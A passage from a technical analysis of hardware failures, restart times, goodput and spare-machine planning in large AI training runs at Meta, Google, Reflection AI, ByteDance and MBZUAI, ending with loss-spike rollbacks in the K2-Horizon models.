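| Communication time-outs | 61 | 9.0% |
| Faulty GPU computation | 50 | 7.4% |
| Software bugs | 48 | 7.1% |
| Machine maintenance | 42 | 6.2% |
| Operating-system kernel faults | 39 | 5.8% |
| System reboots | 38 | 5.6% |
| Numerical errors and silent data corruption | 37 | 5.5% |
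| Network switches and cables | 36 | 5.3% |
| Solid-state disks | 30 | 4.4% |
| Other | 20 | 2.9% |

Faulty GPU computation, the biggest cause of failures in the Llama 3 run, fell to fourth place after Meta fixed specific faults and began removing malfunctioning GPUs more aggressively. PCIe faults, previously negligible, became the second-largest cause. A firmware bug caused a growing number of disks to stop accepting data. The causes changed a lot between two of Meta's clusters, so a failure table from one cluster is a poor guide to what will break in the next.

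The job lost 3–5% of its time to recovery, or five to eight minutes per interruption. Faster diagnosis probably helped. When the job hangs, Meta's software maps which data exchanges are waiting for which others and finds the one that isn't waiting for any other. It then does the same for the GPUs taking part in that exchange, which usually leaves one likely cause. In a test with about 1,500 deliberate failures, the software identified the right machine 97.8% of the time. An analysis takes under five seconds, even for 32,000 GPUs.

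### A failure every 18 minutes

For 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes and a recovery of up to ten minutes. That leaves eight minutes of training in every 18:

(18 − 10) ÷ 18 = 44%

Meta expected a failure every 18 minutes, much more often than the smaller job would suggest. At the smaller job's rate, 12,500 machines would stop about 29 times a day, or once every 50 minutes, and the same arithmetic would give 80% instead of 44%. Meta expected three times as many GPUs to have nearly nine times as many failures. The average GPU would run about 30,000 hours between failures, compared with 83,000 in the smaller job.

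Meta doesn't explain the difference. Early trouble with new machines could be part of it. The network was also more complicated, because a cluster of this size has to span several buildings.

The 18 minutes may instead be a projection from older hardware. Salpekar and colleagues call it an estimate in one place and production data in another. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites an earlier projection of 0.23 hours between failures for a job on 131,072 GPUs, which scales to 18 minutes for 100,000. That projection appears to come from *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024), a study of 11 months of jobs on two Meta clusters with 24,000 older A100 GPUs. Kokolis and colleagues checked their failure model only against jobs of up to about 4,000 GPUs. The match may be a coincidence, but if it isn't, the 44% combines a restart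 time measured on new hardware with a failure rate extrapolated from old hardware, and the true figure could be closer to 80%.

### Where the ten minutes go

Meta timed the stages of a restart on clusters of different sizes.

| Stage | Time on about 98,000 GPUs |
|---|---|
| Finding a replacement machine | Up to 5 minutes, or much less with spares on standby |
| Setting up connections between GPUs | About 200 seconds |
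| Starting software, checking machines, loading the checkpoint | Little more than on smaller clusters |
| First training step | About 200 seconds, against 20 for a normal step |

The first step is slow because the software has to compile code, load the first batches of data and prepare the next checkpoint. The time it took varied a lot, and Meta didn't have the resources to repeat the tests at this scale, so the breakdown is approximate.

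Setting up connections took only 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs, but nearly twelve times as long on six times as many. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), a paper on Meta's communication software, attributes the growth to how Nvidia's standard library first connects GPUs to one another. Every GPU has to contact the same one first, so they queue, and on 100,000 GPUs the last in line waits 100 seconds. Beyond about 64,000 GPUs the queue overflows and some connections drop without an error message. Each GPU also calculates the layout of the network, which took 10 seconds on 48,000 GPUs, and this work grows with the square of the cluster's size.

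The standard library took more than four minutes in total on 96,000 GPUs. Meta replaced the single queue with a shared directory, which cut that stage from 18.5 seconds to 4.1 on 16,000 GPUs. It also rewrote the slow calculations. Creating the main group of connections became up to 11 times faster.

This is hard to reconcile with the 200 seconds that Salpekar and colleagues measured, since they also used Meta's modified software. They may have used an earlier version, or the 200 seconds may include setting up the smaller groups of connections that a job also needs. Much of the ten minutes may therefore be avoidable, although they doubted that more optimisation could stop restarts from getting slower as clusters grow.

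### What the 44% leaves out

In the 44% figure, only the ten minutes when the cluster stands still count as lost. Salpekar and colleagues left out the time spent repeating work since the last checkpoint, which Kokolis and colleagues had counted as unproductive. Xie and colleagues calculated how much work is lost this way. Meta's runs commonly save to storage every 100 steps, and a step takes about 20 seconds, so the saves are about 33 minutes apart. A failure therefore destroys 16.7 minutes of work on average, which is longer than the restart takes.

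With failures every 18 minutes, the problem is worse than that average suggests. If they came at perfectly regular intervals, the run would never reach its next checkpoint. Real failures are irregular, so some intervals succeed. Adding a restart of length R after each failure to the formula in Epoch AI's appendix gives the useful share of a run that saves every T minutes:

useful share = T ÷ [(M + R) × (e^(T/M) − 1)]

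With M = 18 and R = 10, saving every 33 minutes gives 22% useful time. Saving every two minutes would give about 60%, ignoring the time the saves take, and a run that lost no work would reach at most 64%. (This ceiling is higher than 44% because the formula counts the 18 minutes from when training resumes, while Meta counts them from the failure.) Epoch AI's in-memory copies would make such frequent saves practical, so they could nearly triple the useful time of a run like this, but they would not reduce the 36% spent recovering from failures.

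The 95–97% that Meta reports for its smaller job may also exclude repeated work. If that job saved every 33 minutes, repeated work alone would have taken 11% of its time, so either it saved much more often or the figure leaves this work out.

### Restarting one group at a time

Meta's remedy uses the fact that in data parallelism each group of chips holds a full copy of the model. If one group fails, the others still have everything they need to continue. Meta split the cluster into 12 groups of 8,192 GPUs and changed what happens after a failure:

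1. At the end of each step, GPUs in the same position in different groups exchange gradients. When a machine fails, its counterparts receive nothing, and after 60 seconds the software treats the group as lost.
2. The software checks each surviving group. If all its GPUs completed the exchange, the group updates its parameters and moves on. Otherwise it discards the gradients and repeats the step.
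3. The surviving groups continue at 11/12 of the cluster's normal speed.
4. Meanwhile the failed group gets a replacement machine, restarts, and rebuilds the connections among its own GPUs.
5. To rejoin, it copies the model's state from the memory of the healthy groups while they train the next step. At the end of that step it contributes a gradient of zero and receives the sum of the others' gradients. Since it applies the same sum to the same state, it ends up with the same parameters as the others.

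The zero gradient lets the group catch up without the others waiting for it. The group needs only the result of the work it missed, whereas in most computer systems a copy that has fallen behind has to redo that work.

Nvidia's library can't drop or add members during a run, so Meta wrote its own software to exchange data between groups. CPUs decide which groups take part, and GPUs move the data. In tests, the software was about as fast as the standard library. More groups would reduce the capacity lost in each failure, but each group needs memory for a complete copy of the state, so Meta settled on 10 to 20.

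Meta tested the method once at full size by killing one of the 12 groups during training of a model with several trillion parameters. The whole cluster stalled for about three minutes, roughly twice as long as the engineers expected. A feature that smooths sudden changes in power draw caused 45 seconds of the delay, and a bug caused another 45. When the failed group rejoined, the cluster stalled for another 100 seconds, partly because of the slow first step. Between the two stalls, the other 11 groups ran at full speed.

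The total stall was therefore about four minutes and 40 seconds, but Meta calculates the benefit with three minutes. It fixed both faults after the test, and the lower figure seems to assume that the fixes work. Meta had not yet repeated the test when it published. In every 18 minutes, the cluster would then train at full speed for eight, stall for three and run with 11 groups for seven:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 = 80%

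(The paper prints 11/18 in place of 11/12, which would give 68%.) With the stalls that Meta measured, the result is 72%.

The surviving groups never go back to a checkpoint, so they repeat at most one 20-second step. A conventional run that saves every 33 minutes would reach only about 22%, so the gain over it is larger than the rise from 44% to 80%.

Steps with a missing group use less data, which could harm the model. The full-size test was too short to show whether it does, so Meta used 256 GPUs to train small models, each with 3 billion active parameters, on 500 billion tokens. Engineers removed up to three groups at a time, in some tests for 4,000 steps. The loss fluctuated more while groups were missing, but the finished models did about as well as those from uninterrupted runs, both in loss and on tests of coding, reasoning, mathematics and general text. Lowering the learning rate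 in proportion to the square root of the share of healthy groups reduced the fluctuations. Salpekar and colleagues acknowledge that small tests may not carry over to full size, but point out that almost nobody can afford to compare several full-size runs.

Other researchers have sped up restarts while keeping all the chips in step. Xie and colleagues replaced a failed machine with a spare, without ending the job, in under 40 seconds on up to 512 GPUs. Connections take little time to set up on so few GPUs, so the result may not hold for 100,000. Kim and colleagues kept the model in memory that survives a crash and had a second training process ready to take over. On clusters of up to 72 GPUs, this made recovery 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than the best checkpoint systems they tested. In a simulation of 131,072 GPUs with a failure every ten minutes, the system spent more than 95% of the time training.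 But the method works only if the affected hardware is still usable. In 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, restarting on the same hardware fixed only 22.7% of failures.

### Training through failures at Google

Google has used a method like Meta's to train a real model. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a run on several groups of 8,960 TPUs, Google's own AI chips, in more than one data centre. Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour, about as often as Meta expects for 100,000 GPUs. After each failure, the system dropped the affected block of chips and continued at about 97% of normal speed. Reconfiguring took tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more to wait for healthy machines.

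The chips were computing for 93.4% of the run. Google calls this share goodput in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) and compares it with 97% for the smaller Gemini 1.0 run. The larger run lost more than twice as much of its time despite the newer method, but far less than Meta expects to lose. Google attributes about half of the lost time to reconfigurations and half to rare cases in which the method failed. The reconfigurations therefore took about two minutes an hour, which fits four interruptions of 30 seconds each. The 93.4% figure is the best evidence that a very large run can stay productive despite frequent failures, since it comes from an entire production run, not a single test.

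Even so, the whole Gemini 2.5 run pauses briefly for each failure, and those pauses add up as clusters grow. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google method that avoids these pauses by not requiring groups to finish steps together. DiLoCo is short for "distributed low-communication". Each group trains its own copy of the model on its own data. The copies drift apart, so a separate program on ordinary processors keeps pulling them back together. The parameters are split into 24 pieces, and the program handles one piece per step. It collects that piece from the available groups, waits briefly for late ones, and combines their changes, giving more weight to groups that have processed more data. Then it sends the result to all the groups, which have kept training in the meantime. The program leaves out a failed group until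 it returns. The returning group copies the state of a healthy group and applies the updates it missed.

Google simulated the goodput of this method with an arbitrarily chosen failure rate and cluster sizes. The rate, an average of one failure per chip per year, is more than three times the per-GPU rate Meta expects for 100,000 GPUs, so the smallest simulated cluster fails as often as about half a million of Meta's GPUs would.

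| Simulated chips | 150,000 | 600,000 | 1.2 million | 2.4 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time between failures | 3.5 min | 53 sec | 26 sec | 13 sec |
| Synchronous, stops at every failure | 72% | 38% | 27% | 18% |
| Synchronous, drops failed chips | 88% | 69% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 groups | 98% | 94% | 88% | 80% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 groups | 99% | 96% | 93% | 86% |

The simulation assumes that reconfiguring takes tens of seconds. With Meta's ten-minute restarts, a conventional run that failed every 3.5 minutes would train for at most 26% of the time, not 72%. Decoupled DiLoCo's advantage also depends on the baseline. In Google DeepMind's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026), Douillard compares the method's 88% on 1.2 million chips with 27% for a run that stops at every failure. The technical paper compares it with 58% for a run that drops failed chips, which is fairer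 because Google already trains that way.

In a real test, Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight groups across four US regions. Training ran about as fast as it would have in one data centre, and more than ten times as fast as synchronous training over the same links. Douillard, Rush and colleagues call the comparison with synchronous training somewhat contrived, because a developer who planned to train that way across regions would reserve much more network capacity.

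To test model quality, the developers trained small models on real chips, removing groups to match the simulated failures. With eight groups and a simulated failure every 26 seconds, a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for a synchronous run without failures. On image benchmarks, the scores were 58.6 and 58.7. A 2-billion-parameter model did somewhat worse with 16 groups, but the developers expect larger models and more training data to reduce the gap.

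After the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant, the results were more mixed. The 5-billion-parameter model trained through simulated failures scored higher than the synchronous one on a mathematics test (28.7 against 23.8) but lower on a knowledge test (18.3 against 21.4). Without simulated failures, Decoupled DiLoCo scored 35.4 on the mathematics test. Differences this large in both directions are probably mostly noise, so a loss of quality of a few points could easily go undetected. The largest model in the quality comparisons had 9 billion parameters, and the model in Meta's test on 98,000 GPUs had hundreds of times more.

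## Restarts and scheduling in Reflection's Beam run

Beam's pretraining used 6,144 GPUs, a sixteenth of the number in Meta's largest test, yet it lost 23% of its time. Google's much bigger Gemini 2.5 run lost under 7%. The New York company Reflection AI announced Beam on 5 October 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*). It released the weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run the model, on 16 October (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). Reflection has published unusually detailed figures on how the run lost time.

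### Where the 21.9 days went

Pretraining took 21.9 days. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 103 recoveries and a goodput of 77.0%, so about five days did not go toward training steps kept in the final model. Reflection used the cluster for other work, which it doesn't describe, for 1.7 of those days. Excluding that time, the run took 20.2 days and had a goodput of about 83%.

The other 3.3 lost days work out to 47 minutes per recovery, but the median time from a failure to the first resumed step was 9.7 minutes. Noticing the failure, shutting down the old processes and assigning machines took 5.5 minutes, and starting the training software took 4.2. If the average restart time was close to the median, the 103 restarts took 0.7 days in total.

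That leaves about 2.6 days for repeated steps and for stoppages much longer than the median, which Reflection doesn't report separately. It saved a checkpoint every 250 steps. If repeated steps explained all 2.6 days, each failure would have lost 37 minutes of work on average, and the checkpoints would have been more than an hour apart. A few long outages probably explain part of the time, since they would barely change the median.

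Goodput also doesn't account for the slow running after each restart. Beam took a median of 34 minutes to return to 90% of its normal speed and 50 minutes to reach 95%. Reflection calls this the "MFU climb" and doesn't say what caused it. The climb lowered average utilisation from 21% to 18%, so the 16.9 days of kept steps amount to about 14.5 days of work at full speed. Since Reflection rounded both percentages, the time lost could be from 1.6 to 3.1 days.

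| Where the time went | Days | Share of the run | Lowers goodput? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept steps, at normal speed | 14.5 | 66% | No |
| Slow running after restarts | 2.4 | 11% | No |
| Repeated steps and long stoppages | 2.6 | 12% | Yes |
| Other work on the cluster | 1.7 | 8% | Yes |
| Restarts, at the median length | 0.7 | 3% | Yes |

By this estimate, Beam took 7.4 days longer than an uninterrupted run would have, an overrun of about 50%. An estimate based on the token count puts the overrun closer to nine days, because at full speed the cluster would have processed all 23.8 trillion training tokens in about 13 days.

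Reflection estimates that a typical restart took roughly an hour from start to finish. The average loss per recovery was higher, at about 80 minutes of full-speed training, counting restarts, repeated steps, long stoppages and slow running.

After 19 of the 103 restarts, the job crashed again before it had regained its speed. That is about what chance would produce, so it is weak evidence that restarts were causing new failures. The job ran for about four and a half hours between stops on average. If failures came at random, about 17 of the 103 restarts would be followed by another failure within 50 minutes.

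### Goodput after the fixes

With a fifth of the steps left, Reflection stopped the job and relaunched it with all the infrastructure fixes it had accumulated. These included better hardware fault detection, new alert thresholds and a different checkpoint frequency. Goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3%.

The fixes probably improved goodput by less than these figures suggest. The earlier figure may include the 1.7 days of other work. If all of those days came before the relaunch, goodput without them was already about 81%. The later figure covers only 3.4 days, and a serious outage might not occur in so short a period.

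Beam's next training stage also had lower goodput than the last days of pretraining. In this stage, which Reflection calls midtraining, the model learned to handle longer texts. Goodput was 81.3% over 69 hours with texts of up to 32,000 tokens, and 86.1% over 25 hours with texts of up to 512,000. Midtraining presumably ran with the same fixes.

The overall figure may also be slightly too high. Weighting the two percentages by days gives 76.2%, while weighting them by steps (80% and 20%) gives exactly 77.0%, a difference of about four hours.

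### What stopped the run

Excluding days spent on other work, the job stopped on average every 4.7 hours, or once per 29,000 GPU-hours. Llama 3's training stopped about once per 50,000 GPU-hours, and Meta's later job on 32,000 GPUs stopped once per 83,000. Reflection concluded that how often the job stopped depended more on the cluster than on Reflection's software, so it focused on reducing the time lost to each stop.

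Reflection trained Beam on Nvidia's GB300 systems, whose chips are newer than those Meta used. Each rack holds 72 GPUs in 18 machines. The GPUs in a rack share a fast internal network, so a fault in one of its switches can affect many of them at once. Reflection attributes most of the network's link faults to the switches.

Several power failures made every machine unusable at once. Individual machines also crashed without warning, and the cloud provider traced most of these crashes to power faults and quickly fixed them.

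Network card failures were harder to notice because a bug in the version of Nvidia's communication library that Reflection first used kept them from producing an error. Instead of crashing, the job hung until a separate timer killed it. Nvidia fixed the bug in the next version, and Reflection used a workaround in the meantime.

Storage and authentication problems also disrupted the run. The shared file system slowed down or became unreachable several times, twice because of changes to the network outside the cluster. The credentials the job used to identify itself to other services also expired mid-run and crashed it. Reflection had written a fix, but too late to include it in the software version frozen for the run, so it had to add the fix while the run was under way.

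To shorten restarts, Reflection had a few chips read the checkpoint from storage and pass it on to the others. It also kept compiled GPU code on each machine's disk, so the job didn't have to recompile it at every restart. A repaired machine had to pass a stress test of at least two hours before it could rejoin the cluster. Two engineers were on call at any time, and they recorded every failure and restart in a shared logbook, as OPT-175B's engineers had done. Software now handled routine failures and alerted the engineers when a job didn't recover by itself within a set time.

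### Failures during reinforcement learning

Beam's final stages included about four weeks of reinforcement learning on roughly 10,500 GPUs. In this kind of training, the model attempts tasks such as fixing software, automatic checks score the attempts, and the training makes successful behaviour more likely. Beam made more than 100 million attempts.

About 80% of the machines ran the model to produce attempts, and most of the rest updated its parameters. The two kinds of work didn't run in lockstep, so a failure among the machines producing attempts stopped only the affected group. The scheduler restarted that group, on other machines if necessary, while the updates continued. Only a failure among the machines updating the parameters forced the whole job to restart.

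Reflection recorded 99 failures in this stage:

| Outcome | Failures |
|---|---|
| Software recovered the job without help | 89 |
| Automatic recovery broke off before it finished | 7 |
| Automatic recovery failed and an engineer restored service | 2 |
| Service returned, but the log doesn't show how | 1 |

About 16% of the failures hit the machines updating the parameters, so the whole job restarted about every 42 hours, compared with every 4.7 hours in pretraining. Restarts were less frequent partly because that group had only 1,600 to 2,100 GPUs. The hardware also seems to have been more reliable. Across the whole stage there was one failure per 71,000 GPU-hours, less than half the rate in pretraining, although Reflection may have counted failures differently in the two stages.

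Each of these restarts also repeated less work. The job saved a checkpoint every two steps, so a failure lost at most two steps of work. In one restart that Reflection timed, loading the checkpoint took only 11.8% of the time from the failure to the next completed step.

Reflection gives no goodput for this stage, so the 89 automatic recoveries don't show that it was 90% productive. Reflection also warns that a successful recovery doesn't prove the job kept its progress. Finished attempts could disappear with the machines that stored them, and interrupted ones had to restart from the beginning. When one fault took down several racks, the job lost about 7% of the groups of attempts in a training batch, a loss Reflection considered acceptable.

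### ByteDance's 97%

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reports much better results on a larger cluster. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, a system that detects failures and restarts jobs. In a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs, ByteRobust achieved effective training time of up to 97%.

ByteDance also reports 38,236 failures with a clear error message and 5,948 without one, such as hangs and slowdowns. These counts cover all 778,135 jobs run on its training platform over three months. If all these failures had occurred in the 9,600-GPU run, it would have failed about every three minutes.

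A separate table covers only two large runs. One trained a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. The other trained a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of them, as Beam does. The incidents include restarts that engineers requested to change the code or data.

| | Beam pretraining | ByteDance, dense model | ByteDance, mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 6,144 | 9,600 | 9,600 |
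| Length | 21.9 days | About 3 months | About 1 month |
| Stops | 103 | 175 | 125 |
| Time between stops | 4.7 hours | 12 hours | 6 hours |
| GPU-hours per stop | 29,000 | 118,000 | 55,000 |
| Average time lost per stop | 47 minutes | At least 22 minutes | Not given |

Beam therefore had lower goodput than the dense run because it stopped more than twice as often and lost about twice as much time per stop. If Beam had matched the dense run on either measure alone, it would have lost 6–8% of its 20.2 days instead of 16.5%.

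The 22 minutes is a minimum because the dense run never sustained more than 97% effective training time. Effective training time fell later in both ByteDance runs, when engineers introduced new code for long texts and the machines failed more often. The mixture-of-experts run did worse than the dense one, partly because its many custom optimisations led to more restarts and code rollbacks. The table may also omit incidents that ByteRobust didn't resolve.

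Hardware explains some of the difference in how often the runs stopped. ByteDance used Nvidia's previous generation of GPUs, in ordinary eight-GPU machines. The mixture-of-experts run had twice as many stops per GPU-hour as the dense run on the same cluster, so the type of model and the engineers' own changes matter too.

ByteRobust shortens each stop by checking network cards every 30 seconds and operating systems every two seconds, instead of waiting about ten minutes for a communication timeout. When a job hangs, it compares what the software is doing on each machine and removes the whole group that looks different. In the 9,600-GPU job, a group could be eight machines, of which usually only one or two were faulty. Wan and colleagues accept losing the healthy machines because thousands of GPUs would sit idle during a search for the faulty ones.

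The system also saves a checkpoint to the machines' ordinary memory at every step, with backup copies on other machines, which slows training by less than 0.9%. Non-urgent code changes wait for the next failure, or up to 24 hours, so that one restart can both recover the run and apply the changes. Finding the fault and restarting still took 71 minutes on average when the loss became an invalid number.

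ByteDance's engineers kept improving the training code during the runs, and by the end the mixture-of-experts model trained 1.58 times as fast as at the start. Its effective training time doesn't reflect the slower early speed.

### Why a job needs all its machines at once

A cluster usually runs many jobs, and software called a scheduler decides which machines each one gets. In synchronous training, a job with 1,500 of the 1,536 machines it needs can't train. If the scheduler assigned machines one at a time, two large jobs could each hold half a cluster and wait forever for the other half. Schedulers therefore use gang scheduling, which gives a job all its machines together or none.

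Gang scheduling makes large jobs hard to start, because the small jobs using the machines rarely all finish at the same time. The scheduler can keep machines empty until enough are free, which wastes them, or preempt less important jobs, which means stopping them to make room. A preempted job goes back in the queue and later resumes from its own checkpoint, if it has one.

The 2024 study by Kokolis and colleagues shows both the benefits and the drawbacks of preemption. It covered two research clusters at Meta, with about 16,000 and 8,000 GPUs, that ran thousands of jobs a day. Jobs of around 4,000 GPUs made up less than 1% of the total but used 12% of the GPU time. Any job could lose its machines to a more important one after running for two hours. About one job in ten did, while the clusters stayed more than 80% busy.

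Each time a large job failed, the scheduler could preempt other jobs, stopping them to free replacement machines. One 1,024-GPU job failed and rejoined the queue 35 times, causing 548 preemptions of jobs that held more than 7,000 GPUs in total. Preemptions of this kind accounted for 16% of the computing time that the clusters lost to hardware failures. A goodput figure for the large job alone would not include that loss.

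Waiting in the queue can delay a job as much as a slow restart can. Kokolis and colleagues included this wait in a job's elapsed time when they calculated its effective training time. On the clusters they studied, Meta also cut the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs from 14% to 4% by removing machines that failed repeatedly.

### Why the machines must be close together

The run also needed its machines in the right racks. A GPU in Beam can exchange data about 18 times as fast with GPUs in its own rack as with GPUs in another. Reflection arranged the model so that pieces of the same layer, which exchange data most often, were in one rack. Sixteen healthy machines spread over two racks therefore could not substitute for sixteen in one rack.

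Reflection's scheduler assigned machines in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16, and used 16 of the 18 machines in each rack. Beam's pretraining needed 96 racks at 64 GPUs per rack, which left over 192 machines with 768 GPUs.

Reflection graded its machines on their condition and ran the main job on the best 16 of the 18 in each rack. The other two ran less important work, which the scheduler could stop when the main job needed a replacement machine. The scheduler ranked all jobs in strict order, so it was always clear which one to stop.

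Developers can keep spares at several distances from the job. Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin (2026), in *AIReSim*, describe three arrangements in their simulator of training clusters:

- Warm standbys already belong to the job and can replace a failed machine without another round of scheduling.
- Other machines in the job's working pool stand idle but ready. The job has to go through scheduling again to use them.
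- A separate pool runs other jobs, so its machines aren't wasted, but the training job has to wait while the scheduler clears them.

In a simulated job on 4,096 machines, the recovery time after each failure affected the total training time most. The wait for machines from the separate pool mattered less, and adding more than a few dozen extra machines made no real difference. Pattabiraman and colleagues used illustrative settings rather than Meta's real ones, and they caution that other clusters could give different results.

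ByteDance uses each machine's past failure rate to choose how many warm standbys to keep, enough to cover simultaneous failures on 99 days out of 100. A job on 1,024 machines needs only four. The calculation assumes machines fail one at a time, so the standbys would run out if ByteRobust removed a group of eight.

### How many spares a rack needs

Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani (2026), in *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs*, model the same decision for Meta's clusters. They assume that a tray, the unit that slides into a rack, runs for 20,000 hours between failures and takes 24 hours to repair. At any moment, the chance that a given tray is out of service is:

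q = 24 ÷ (20,000 + 24) ≈ 0.12%

Applied to Beam's racks of 18 machines, this gives the number of spares needed. If machines fail independently, the chance that exactly k of the 18 are out is:

P(k) = [18! ÷ (k! × (18 − k)!)] × qᵏ × (1 − q)¹⁸⁻ᵏ

A job that uses all 18 machines is short whenever at least one is unavailable, which happens 2.1% of the time. With one spare, the job is short only when at least two are unavailable, and the chance falls to 0.02%. With two spares, it is about 0.00014%.

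A synchronous job is held up if even one rack is short of machines, so the chance of a shortage in any of the 96 racks has to be small. The last column uses a more pessimistic failure rate from Beam's run, which assumes that each of the 103 stops put a machine out of service for a day. That is too pessimistic, since some stops had causes such as expired credentials.

| Spare machines per rack | GPUs used per rack | Chance that some rack is short, at Meta's rate | At Beam's rate |
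|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 87% | 99.7% |
| 1 | 68 | 2.1% | 14% |
| 2 | 64 | 0.01% | 0.3% |

With no spares, the job would almost always be waiting for a repair. One spare would be nearly enough if Beam's machines were as reliable as Meta's trays, but at Beam's failure rate some rack would be short of machines for about three of the 21.9 days. Two spares would reduce this to an hour or two. The second spare also takes less capacity away from training than it seems to, because the scheduler's largest block was 16 machines and a seventeenth wouldn't have fitted into it.

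Spares inside a rack don't help when the whole rack fails, so a cluster also needs spare racks. Quirk and colleagues assume one whole-rack failure per rack every 10,000 hours, or about one every four days across 96 racks. The number of spare racks needed depends on how many spares each rack has, as their results for a cluster of 73,728 GPUs show.

| Use of each 72-GPU rack | Racks kept spare | Share of all GPU time that is productive | Output, in equivalent GPUs |
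|---|---|---|---|
| 72 working | 8.6% | 68.8% | 59,821 |
| 64 working, 8 spare | 1.4% | 68.5% | 61,134 |

The productive share is low because idle spares count as lost time, along with checkpoints, restarts and repeated work. It is slightly lower with spares in each rack, but that layout is still about 2% ahead overall because idle GPUs use little power, and the working ones can use the power saved to run 3.4% faster. Reflection also split each rack into 64 working GPUs and 8 spares, but it ran other work on the spares, so it probably gained less speed and got some use from the spares instead.

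Smaller blocks would need fewer spares, because a failure would take fewer healthy GPUs out of service. Quirk and colleagues found that blocks of 36 GPUs would waste the least time under most conditions. But the model trains more slowly when its pieces are spread over more blocks, and at Meta's settings this outweighs the savings.

Placement rules can also leave machines idle. In Meta's clusters, the number of working racks in each 256-rack zone has to be a multiple of the size of the groups that train together. If a group needed 16 racks and the zone needed three spares, only 240 of the remaining 253 racks could be used for the large job, leaving 13 useful only for smaller jobs.

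Meta uses the model to design its training clusters and has checked it against a simulator. The results agreed to within 1%, but both used the same assumptions. The calculation for Beam's racks also assumes that machines fail independently, but when power failures shut down Reflection's whole cluster, the spares went down too.

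## Loss spikes and rollbacks in the K2-Horizon runs

Most of the failures in Beam's run left the model unharmed, but a loss spike can damage both the model and its latest checkpoint. K2-Horizon, a set of six language models, has an unusually complete public record of such spikes. The Institute of Foundation Models at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi launched the models on 3 September 2026 and released their weights, code and training data (MBZUAI, 2026). In *K2-Horizon*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed the loss at every step of all six pretraining runs, including stretches that the team later discarded.

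The largest model has 375 billion parameters and activates 23 billion of them for each token, about as many as Beam does. Its pretraining took 450,000 steps and 15.1 trillion tokens. After 210,000 steps, the team changed the mix of training data, reset the optimiser and continued from the same parameters for another 240,000 steps.

### Measuring a spike

The loss falls during training and fluctuates from step to step, so no fixed value separates a spike from noise. Liu and colleagues compare each step with the recent past, using a score from *K2-V2* (2025), the institute's report on an earlier 70-billion-parameter model:

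z = (loss − median loss) ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

The median covers a trailing window of 1% of the run. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance between a loss in that window and the median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the fluctuations follow a bell curve. A few extreme values in the window barely change the median or MAD, so one spike doesn't hide the next.

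A step with z above 5 counts as a spike. Bell-curve noise would produce one about every 3.5 million steps, which is longer than any of these runs. In one small phase 1 spike, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, a z of about 15. One unit of z was therefore about 0.012 of loss, and a loss of about 0.95 would have counted as a spike.

A spike episode lasts from the first step with z above 5 until z stays below 2 for three steps in a row. On the steps that led to the final model, half of the flagship's phase 1 episodes lasted four steps or fewer. The median episode peaked at a z of about 17 and the largest at about 950.

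A run that rolls back to a checkpoint repeats some steps. Liu and colleagues therefore counted episodes separately on the kept path, which led to the final model, and on the branches discarded in rollbacks. They scored both against the kept path's median and MAD.

### How the monitor decides to restart

The team used the z-score for analysis after the fact. During the flagship's training, a simpler monitor ran every 30 minutes and checked the last 35 minutes of losses, so consecutive checks overlapped. If it found ten consecutive steps with every loss above 0.97 and at least one above 1.2, it stopped the run and relaunched it from the last checkpoint at or before the first of those steps. The team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps. A looser test, for five steps above 0.95 with at least one above 0.99, only sent a notification.

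The ten-step requirement lets the run continue through brief spikes. The K2-V2 team had found that narrow spikes often corrected themselves, while wide ones sometimes hurt the model's performance on later tests. Because every restart uses computing time, the team reserved automatic rollbacks for wide spikes.

The limits are absolute values of the loss, so they work for only one stretch of training. The loss averaged 0.88 at the end of phase 1. Phase 2 used new data, and the loss averaged 1.10 over the first 100 steps and 0.98 over the last 1,000, so ordinary steps would often have exceeded the 0.97 limit. The published limits evidently applied to phase 1, and the team would have had to raise them for phase 2.

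One wide spike began at step 84,114 of phase 1. The loss climbed from about 0.9 to 5.4, stayed above 2 for 151 steps and was still high when the run stopped at step 84,547. Under the monitor's rule, the run would have gone back to step 84,000, but it resumed from step 82,000, probably because an engineer chose a safer point. The replay passed the same steps without trouble. The rollback discarded about 2,550 steps, about 2,100 of them from before the spike.

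### Spikes and rollbacks by model

Liu and colleagues count a rollback whenever the run went back more than 250 steps, whether the monitor or an engineer triggered it. They count shorter returns as restarts.

| Model | Steps kept | Episodes on kept path | Episodes on discarded branches | Episodes in first 40% of run | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 91% | 3 | 6,005 |
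| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 46% | 1 | 453 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43% | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 52% | 13 | 2,747 |
| 36B (4B active) | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 67% | 5 | 2,072 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 49% | 29 | 4,217 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 62% | 11 | 3,761 |

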